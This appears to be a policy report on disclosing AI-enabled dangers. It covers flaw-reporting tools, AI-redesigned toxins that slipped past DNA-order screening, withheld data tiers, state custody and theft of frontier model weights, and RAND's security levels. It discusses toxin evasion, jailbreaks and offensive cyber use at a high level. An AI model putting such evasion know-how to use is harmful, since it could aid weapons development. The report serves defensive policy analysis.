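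Proposals for a broader system are slightly older. In 2023 Anthropic called for a process for disclosing weaknesses in models. The following year Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would extend the disclosure process used for security flaws to other failures of AI systems. In March 2025 *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a paper by 34 authors who wanted legal protection for outside researchers and a shared system for passing on their reports.

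Several of the same people then built a reporting system, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the number of questions ranged from seven on an OpenAI form to 53 on one from the research organisation MITRE. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems too. Filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

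With FLARE-AI, the biologist would fill in one form. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool won't accept because possessing it can be a crime. Only six answers are compulsory. The software then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it. The biologist can choose among them or download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which makes it less attractive to thieves than a clearinghouse, but each extra recipient could leak the jailbreak.

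One possible recipient is CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. They can also list a flaw in the public catalogue that security teams already use for software. For the biologist, CERT/CC would be the closest thing to the independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, although it can't make a developer fix anything.

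Developers may make little use of FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several organisations promised to connect their systems. But when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool's release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form but couldn't show whether a developer would respond. The biologist could save hours by using FLARE-AI, but would still need to contact each company directly to be reasonably sure that someone had read the report.

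## Protein designs that passed DNA-order screening

In October 2023 two Microsoft scientists found that freely available AI tools could redesign a poison such as ricin so that the software used by DNA suppliers to check orders no longer recognised it. No single company could remove this danger, unlike a jailbreak, which there is usually an identifiable company to block.

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and a few are deadly. Each is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines the chain's shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A laboratory that wants a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience. Many suppliers check the customer's identity and whether the order resembles known dangerous sequences. But an AI tool can rewrite a dangerous protein's sequence so that it looks very different and should still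 fold into much the same shape. Microsoft named its study of these rewritten sequences the Paraphrase Project.

### Detection before and after the patch

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his staff, tested redesigned versions of ricin first. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalls that thousands of these versions got past the screening software at Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies. The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper, reports four suppliers, perhaps because it combines this first test with the larger one that followed.

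Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the larger test in *Science* in October 2025. It covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The team used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 variants, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Four developers of screening software then ran the variants through their products. The software flagged nearly all of the proteins in their original form, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, so it missed variants because of the redesign.

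The published detection rates cover different sets of variants, so they are easy to misread. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one product flagged about 23% of the variants before the fix, and that the average rose to 72% after most of the developers had upgraded. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average of 97% after the fix. The 97% covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work, while the 72% probably includes many that would be useless to an attacker.

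If the predictions are sound, 97% is the better guide to the danger, and about 3% of the worrying designs still get through. But comparing 23% with 97% would exaggerate the improvement, because 23% is the rate for one product and 97% is an average over a more selective group. AIChE's statement that the unpatched software missed "hundreds" of dangerous sequences is also hard to reconcile with the 23%. If that rate applied to the full set, one product alone would have missed more than 58,000.

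### What nobody made in a laboratory

The team predicted the variants' shapes by computer but did not make any of them. It assumed that a protein with nearly the same shape as the original toxin might still be poisonous. Making new forms of ricin to test this would have created the hazard the team wanted to prevent, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts work with ricin.

The Microsoft team proved that its designs could pass the check, but not that making them would have produced anything dangerous. By contrast, someone who finds a software zero-day can normally prove that an exploit works by running it on a spare machine. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of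 the designs may be impossible to make. Krasnogor still thought the risk was serious, because AI may make the laboratory work easier too.

Ikonomova and colleagues have since tested this indirectly. In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* (2025), they redesigned harmless proteins in a similar way and produced the redesigned versions. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) says this work suggests that the AI tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that patched software misses it. This is reassuring about the tools Ikonomova and colleagues tested, though they used harmless proteins only as stand-ins for toxins.

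Wittmann and Wheeler's team also checked whether the patched software recognised redesigned genes in shorter pieces. Two of the four products did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the test used only designs that at least three of the products had already detected at full length, so it provides little evidence about the designs they had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use the software, so they know it well but also have an interest in its reputation.

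### Two years from discovery to publication

Horvitz followed the software practice of coordinated disclosure.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the weakness and tells two suppliers, a few government contacts and a small workshop |
| Within about two weeks | The main screening platforms have a first patch |
| About July 2024 | Microsoft's team briefs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations |
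| December 2024 | The team releases a first paper without the most sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | Science publishes the full study, and researchers can apply for the withheld data |

The first notices relied heavily on personal contacts. Horvitz reached Twist through its chief executive and the White House through his work with its science office. An official there called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, read the first paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it. A graduate student with the same result would have found it much harder to reach the right people.

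The consortium's members learned of the discovery about nine months after it was made, three times as long as Project Zero's 90-day limit. The delay did the public little harm, because ordinary people, unlike software users, had no patch to install. It may have mattered more to suppliers. Those using one of the main screening platforms may have received the first fix without knowing why, but it had been tested only on ricin, and companies with their own software had to wait for a fix.

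The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts and officials they consulted wanted full openness so that others could build better defences, while others thought the details should never be published. When the team submitted a cautious version to Science, the reviewers asked for some of the omitted material. Tessa Alexanian, one of the researchers, says readers had found even the first paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

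Delay reduces that benefit of disclosure. James Diggans of Twist, another of the researchers, noted when the study appeared that the AI tools they had tested were two years old. Diggans would like to repeat the exercise every six months, but that would be of limited use if each round took two years to publish.

### Who may see the withheld data

The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva where Alexanian was technical lead. The material has three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the third contains the code that produced the sequences.

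An expert biosecurity committee judges the applications, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting the data, and must sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian says most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible purpose should get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply.

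The team sorted the material by how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do, which let it publish more than it had first expected. By the same test, the restriction has limits, because the design tools are public and a skilled person could rebuild the process without IBBIS's help. The tiers mainly keep a shortcut from less skilled people, who would also struggle most to make a toxin afterwards.

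If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over the data. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and the terms allow for releasing material once the danger has passed. Microsoft's account includes no comparable plan for a breach, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't bind someone who steals the data.

The damage from a theft would depend on which tier was stolen. Suppliers could add every stolen sequence to their lists of forbidden orders, but stolen code could produce new sequences that aren't on any list. Each approved applicant who keeps a copy also increases the risk of a leak. IBBIS could reduce that risk by letting applicants run their analyses on its own computers.

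A report by Carter and Butchello for the biosecurity group NTI | bio makes a related proposal for biological AI models, with stricter identity checks for more dangerous models. In the review *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia praises the idea but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward researchers for releasing code and models openly, and a controlled service costs money to run for years.

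Microsoft and its partners used the IBBIS arrangement again in July 2026. They published the overall results of the test on shorter pieces of DNA but withheld the sequences and which of them each product flagged. They also identified the software makers by number instead of name. If they had named the weakest product, an attacker could have learned which suppliers to try. But the products' performance varied considerably, and a supplier can't tell from the paper which one to buy.

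### Toxic molecules with no maker to warn

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described using a drug-design model to generate toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). These included the nerve agent VX and many unknown molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The team made none of them and did not publish their structures.

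Microsoft could alert the companies that screen DNA orders, but Urbina and colleagues had no equivalent group to tell, because the danger came from the chemistry itself and not from a failed product. Governments restrict certain chemicals and their ingredients, but a new molecule may not be on any list. Adding all 40,000 molecules to a public list would have revealed them to everyone.

The team announced the capability but withheld the resulting structures. By announcing it, they warned other drug designers and governments that ordinary research software could be misused, but also showed anyone with bad intentions that the approach was worth trying. Withholding the structures gave limited protection, since a group with a similar model and the same skills could produce its own in an afternoon. It was still a sensible choice, because the structures would have helped attackers more than defenders,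 who had no way to block them. The predictions may have been wrong about many of the molecules, and making even a known nerve agent is difficult and dangerous.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had argued over a harder case a decade earlier. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people.

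In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked both teams to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared that someone following a full account could start a pandemic, deliberately or through carelessness. Unlike a mistaken decision to publish, a mistaken decision to wait could be reversed.

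Supporters of publication argued that health workers in countries where H5N1 circulated needed to know which changes in the virus to watch for. Other scientists wanted to test vaccines and drugs against viruses with those changes. Redaction also seemed unlikely to keep the findings secret, because Fouchier had already presented the main result at a conference. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

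In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then, members had heard more about the experiments, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the full details only to those who needed them, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the government had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. Nature and Science published the papers in May and June.

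Nobody has publicly linked either paper to an outbreak since, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a rare disaster could still happen. The practical objection to redaction was stronger in 2012 than it is now. The board had proposed withholding the details from the public but had nobody to hold them and vet the people who requested them. IBBIS now does this for Microsoft's data. It is less certain that the same system could cope with an influenza paper, since hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries might have good reasons to apply, some of them during an outbreak.

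### What a patch can cover

Microsoft's patch improved the screening, but ricin is still poisonous, and a redesigned version that worked would be too. The patch helps only when an order passes through a supplier that uses the updated software. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) reports that most screening was still voluntary and uneven in June 2026. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would make screening compulsory in the United States. Some laboratories also have benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it from a supplier.

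A few dozen DNA suppliers can protect a large part of the market, which made the repair easier in one respect than patching Windows against WannaCry. But there are fewer independent defences to fall back on. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that different screening tools tend to share the same weakness, because it often comes from gaps in biological knowledge or errors in public databases. Whoever finds such a weakness has to warn every developer at once, so more people know about it before it is made public.

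The repair may also stop working eventually, because current software still depends on some resemblance to a known danger. Wittmann and Wheeler's team expects it to fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins with almost no such resemblance. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for predicting what a protein would do, regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins. No such system was ready for use in July 2026.

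An embargo on a software flaw can end once people have installed the patch, but details of how to make a virus spread more easily remain usable until a vaccine or treatment reaches most people, which could take years or never happen. Anyone who withholds such details therefore needs someone to guard them indefinitely and periodically review whether the secrecy is still worthwhile.

### Whom a developer could tell

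Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that AI companies and the US government have no established channel for sharing biological findings. She contrasts this with cybersecurity, where attacks are common and people are used to exchanging warnings. A company can also face civil and criminal penalties for sending someone a finding that export controls cover, so its lawyers may reasonably prefer not to share it.

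Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and company staff with security clearances would share classified intelligence and test results, starting with biology. The government could not use what it learned there to punish the companies. A company that found its model could help with a biological weapon would learn whether any known group was trying to make one, which it can't find out by itself.

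A few limited channels exist. Horvitz reached the White House in 2023, and Anthropic promised the government early access to some models after the Fable 5 shutdown. But both depend on the particular company, and neither gives it access to classified intelligence in return.

A classified centre would be less suited to passing on a fix, because the consortium's DNA suppliers are spread across ten countries and most of their staff will never have American clearances. Hersman suggests preparing less secret versions of reports for wider use, but suppliers would have to wait while someone wrote and approved them.

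The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, hosted by IBBIS, is an existing civilian channel for handling flaws in screening software. It includes all the major developers of that software and the Frontier Model Forum. It has handled the Paraphrase findings and a second set from a study led by BGU, an Israeli university, and is setting up a permanent group for future reports. Its finances are separate from the endowment for Microsoft's data. According to its appeal on the funding site Manifund, it has enough money until the end of 2026 and would have to slow down after that without more.

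## Frontier model weights in government hands

A secret exploit gives an agency a way into one product. If the agency had the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, it could produce new exploits as it needed them, and the developer could not watch or stop it. Governments have certainly used models of this kind, but it is much less clear whether any government has its own copy of one.

### Using, hosting and holding

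When officials say that an agency "has" a model, they can mean very different arrangements, which leave the developer with different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the developer can still do | Public evidence from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency uses the developer's service | On computers the developer owns or rents | Watch for misuse and cut the agency off | The NSA and CISA have used Mythos models through Project Glasswing |
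| A classified network hosts the model | Inside a closed network, often one that a cloud company runs | Enforce its contract, but probably not switch the model off remotely | Spy agencies run classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud |
| The government holds its own copy | Wherever the government puts them | Very little | None for a current model whose weights are private |

The NSA had Mythos Preview by April 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the agency was using the model, though most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that the agency was using it for attack, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber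 Planning*, it was unclear whether the model had been used in any live operation.

There is better evidence of defensive use. An official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies (KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner said the model had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours, but another official said that Warner had misunderstood the agency's director and that the work was an authorised exercise.

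CISA waited longer for full access to Mythos Preview. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the agency got access around 10 June, about two months after the launch, and that the White House had still not given it clear rules for using the model. An unnamed source told CPO Magazine that one of CISA's teams has since scanned government software with Mythos and found a "large number" of flaws.

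Less is public about hosting on classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story, explains that these networks never connect to the public internet. The weights of any model running on one must therefore be stored inside it. Nobody has publicly explained who may copy, alter or move those weights, and hosting them doesn't by itself entitle an agency to do so. OpenAI came close to a handover in January 2025, when it announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at the government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The models it offered then are now far behind the best.

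No public evidence shows that any state holds its own unrestricted copy of a leading developer's current private model. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a government would probably classify such a copy. The export controls of June 2026 provide slightly better evidence. After Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, parts of the NSA also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Analysts with their own copy and the right to run it would have kept access. The agency may still have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

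Any government can hold the weights of a model that its developer publishes, such as China's Kimi K3.

### Why a state might want its own copy

An agency with its own copy of a model could use it for cyberattacks without showing the developer what it was doing. If the NSA submits a foreign ministry's firewall software to a model on Anthropic's computers, Anthropic could learn what the agency is targeting, and its filters could block the request. On its own machines, the agency can keep the request private and train away the model's safeguards. The agency would also depend less on a stock of old exploits, because it could search a new target's software for vulnerabilities.

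A copy would also free the agency from the supplier's conditions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The White House still let the NSA use Anthropic's technology. The contract that officials were completing in May left out the Pentagon's wording and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. An agency with its own copy would have had less reason to accept that limit, which would benefit the agency but leave Americans with less protection.

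America's allies depend on the American government as well as the supplier for access to frontier models. When Washington restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Britain's AI Security Institute and allied agencies, banks and companies lost access without warning. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* quotes Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, predicting that "every nation will be asking what they need to achieve sovereignty". One answer for Britain would be to keep a copy of the weights on British computers.

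Secrecy could also deny a capability to rivals. Foreign developers can't learn from a model's answers if they can't query it, and they may not pursue an ability they don't know is possible. But this works only if the developer also keeps the model off the market, which means giving up the income that would fund the next one.

### The argument over state custody

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI would soon determine which countries were militarily dominant and that the US government would have to take charge. In his view, private laboratories could not protect their weights from Chinese intelligence, so leaving the weights with a company effectively meant sharing them with China. A government can vet staff, prosecute leakers under secrecy law and use intelligence about who is trying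 to break in.

The security part of the argument has since gained support. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. But a government can guard a company's data centre, or pay for the guards, without taking a copy of the model weights.

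Giving the government a copy of a model's weights could make theft more likely. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the NSA, with better security, has a 2% chance. If both hold a copy and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 6.9%. Government possession reduces the risk only if the government's copy replaces the developer's or the government also improves the developer's security. The NSA and the CIA have both lost large collections of hacking tools, so the NSA's actual risk may be higher than 2%.

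Critics also worry about what a government would do with exclusive control. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that merging Western efforts into one project would probably be a mistake, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power. Competing developers can check one another, and customers can see roughly what the models do. If an agency alone held the most capable model, courts and legislators might not know what questions to ask. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would probably try to sabotage a state project that aimed for dominance.

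Aschenbrenner is right that companies need help defending against foreign intelligence services. His case for government custody of the weights is weaker, because most of that help doesn't require the government to have a copy. The main reasons for it to hold one are offensive operations and independence from suppliers, and the public can't judge how much either is worth. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) accept that governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset, and argue for independent oversight of it.

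### How weights differ from a stockpile of exploits

The thief who took EternalBlue got a finished tool, which no longer worked against machines updated with Microsoft's patch. A thief with the weights of a model like Mythos Preview could use the model to look for another flaw after each patch. The same theft would transfer all the model's other abilities, which might include helping with biology, fraud or building better AI.

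No patch can stop the thief from using the model, because the stolen copy runs without the developer's filters. Anthropic's threat report for September (2026) describes cases in which attackers misused its hosted models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company disrupted each one and shared what it learned with the authorities. It could have done little if the attackers had been running a copy on their own machines. Defenders would have to use a comparable model to find and fix flaws in their software before the thief exploited them.

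A thief would need many specialised chips to run a stolen frontier model, whereas EternalBlue would run on an old laptop. Even the US government is short of these chips. The White House approved a $9 billion request for chips and data centres for the spy agencies, which didn't have the hardware to run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. A criminal gang might be able to run a few copies of a stolen model slowly, while a state with large data centres could run thousands. Running only a few copies would limit how many targets the gang could attack, but it could still shut down a hospital with a single working exploit.

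Weights also lose their relative value sooner than exploits did. Half of Busby's exploits lasted more than five years, but Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If a thief took two months to get a stolen copy working, about five months of the lead would remain. After that, the model would be just as capable, but defenders would have similar ones.

A theft could easily go unnoticed for that long, since copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer that took about 11 months to notice, as the CIA did, would learn of the theft after the model had lost its lead.

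### Two known leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on their own computers. In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious attack to the leak, which is unsurprising, because LLaMA was far weaker than today's models.

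In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. The company had watermarked the copy, which can help a developer trace a leak but not retrieve the file.

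No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have been publicly confirmed since then, though people have taken other secrets from such companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Nobody has reported that the outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 got its weights.

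Two leaks are too few to calculate a rate, but both files apparently leaked through people or organisations the developer had trusted with a copy. A government that holds weights adds another group with access, including the contractors who run its computers.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can imitate a model without stealing its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly described China's distillation of American models as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

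Distillation, often described as theft, transfers much less than a stolen weights file, which gives the thief the complete model at once. An imitator using distillation gets the original's behaviour only on the kinds of question it asked, and still has to train a model of its own. The developer can also interrupt the process by spotting the accounts and closing them.

Distillation and theft of the weights also require different defences. Guarding a data centre doesn't stop distillation, which uses the answers a model gives to paying customers, and an employee can copy the weights even if the developer watches for suspicious accounts. Keeping a model from the public largely prevents distillation, which is an argument for restricting access, but the developer can do that without involving a government.

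*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) responded to the release of Kimi K3. It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped China, because outsiders can't easily separate what a model learned from an American rival's answers from what its developers worked out themselves. If the developers could have built most of the model unaided, secrecy would gain the United States only a few months.

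### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection, which developers and their critics now use as a common scale. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. The last column gives the rough size of the operation Nevo and colleagues had in mind for each level.

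| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
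| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget rises a thousandfold between levels 3 and 5, so a developer can't reach level 5 by making small improvements to its level 3 security. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for disloyal staff. For the higher levels, they also recommend isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

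A speed limit is useful because the file is so large. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the building's outgoing link carried only ten megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, and the developer would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, along with the stricter safeguards it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's level 3 is on its own scale and is not the same as RAND's.

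By December 2025, 11 of the 12 developers with published safety policies had included weight security in them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale and recommends up to level 4, depending on what a model can do. But these policies describe what companies intend to do, and the latest ratings are much less encouraging.

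On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without seeing its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But in August Anthropic had itself written that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new combinations of zero-days, and it added that no leading developer could. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so Anthropic's own statement is better evidence than the leaked rating.

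It is debatable whether level 3 is too low. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post about earlier models, considers level 3 appropriate for those models because the main danger was that criminals would steal and publish the weights. The post accepts that real assurance would take level 5, but advises even a safety-minded company against adopting level 5 unless its rivals do too. A company that isolated its researchers from the internet would presumably fall behind rivals that didn't. The argument for level 3 is weaker for models that can break into well-defended networks, since foreign intelligence services have much more reason to steal those.

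Developers and security specialists are trying to close the gap. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a level 5 standard for AI data centres designed so that researchers can still work productively. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the law should require it.

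These ratings support Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't yet keep weights from a determined state. But they also suggest that a rival may be able to steal the developer's copy whatever the NSA does with its own. The NSA would then be accepting the downsides of exclusive access without having it.

### What an equities review could decide

An equities review usually decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. That choice does not fit a model, because the developer already knows what it built and has no patch to issue, and publishing the weights would give everyone the capability. A review board could still decide whether the government should hold a copy, who should know about it, and whether defenders should get the same capability.

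Suppose that in January 2027 the NSA asks to keep a copy of a new model that finds security flaws better than any on the market. The board could first ask what the agency would gain from having its own copy instead of using a service that the developer runs. If the agency only wants to test American networks, it would probably gain very little. If it wants to attack targets that it can't reveal to the developer, the board has to weigh the benefit of keeping them secret against the risk that someone steals the copy.

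The board would also need to set an end date for the agency's copy. The equities charter's yearly review would be too slow for a model with a seven-month lead, and a review every three months would be more sensible. The board could order the agency to delete its copy once a hosted model could do the same work, because the copy would then add little besides a risk of theft.

Deciding who should know is harder. Legislators and inspectors can't ask about a model they have never heard of, and developers have such models too. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At a minimum, the congressional intelligence committees could receive a list of the weights that agencies hold, with the purpose and location of each copy. The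 list would have to be secret because a thief could use it to find the weights.

The public can sometimes prepare for a capability without learning how it works. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that recent unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist even quantum computers. This gave defenders a useful step to take, although it also revealed to rivals that there was something to find. If the companies' models made those discoveries, someone who stole the weights might be able to use them to make the discoveries again, so keeping the findings secret depends partly on keeping the weights secure.

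The board could do the most good by insisting that defenders get the same capability. While CISA waited two months for Mythos Preview, an agency with a mission to attack was better equipped than the one that protects civilian networks. The board could rule that whenever the NSA receives a model, CISA gets at least a hosted version on the same day, with instructions for using it. It could also require the NSA to submit every flaw the model finds to the ordinary equities process. Otherwise, a single decision to hold a model could leave the NSA with a large stock of exploits that no one had reviewed.

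Equal access would still leave defenders with the slower job, because an agency that uses a model to attack needs one flaw that its target has missed, while CISA has to persuade hundreds of offices to repair all of theirs. According to SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven 'Gold Eagle' Vulnerability Coordination Initiative*, the government's clearinghouse has begun to receive and sort reports of flaws. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that this will be enough. In CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities*, he points out that CISA already lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies have binding deadlines to fix them, but he says auditors keep finding some still open after the deadline.

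## Rules for telling governments about dangerous capabilities

A government can't prepare for a dangerous capability, or decide whether to hold a copy of the model that has it, until somebody reports it. In 2023 Microsoft's Eric Horvitz told the White House about the weakness in DNA screening through personal contacts. In 2026 Amazon's chief executive mentioned the Fable 5 bypass to officials during a call about another subject. Both warnings reached the government, but someone without such connections would have struggled to work out which office to call.

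### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed creating such an office in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and think tanks. They wanted to adapt the coordinated disclosure of software flaws to "dual-use" capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders.

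The process starts with a finder, who may be a developer's own tester, a hired evaluator, a government laboratory or an independent researcher. The finder sends evidence to a coordinator, which would ideally be part of the US government. An outside finder also tells the model's developer. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders". For each type of threat, one agency would lead a working group of defenders, which could also include AI developers, cloud computing companies or DNA suppliers.

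Reporting is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before a dangerous capability becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues think how much time they have depends on whether hostile groups know the capability exists and whether they can get a model that has it. The coordinator would therefore collect only the information it needs to send a report to the right agency.

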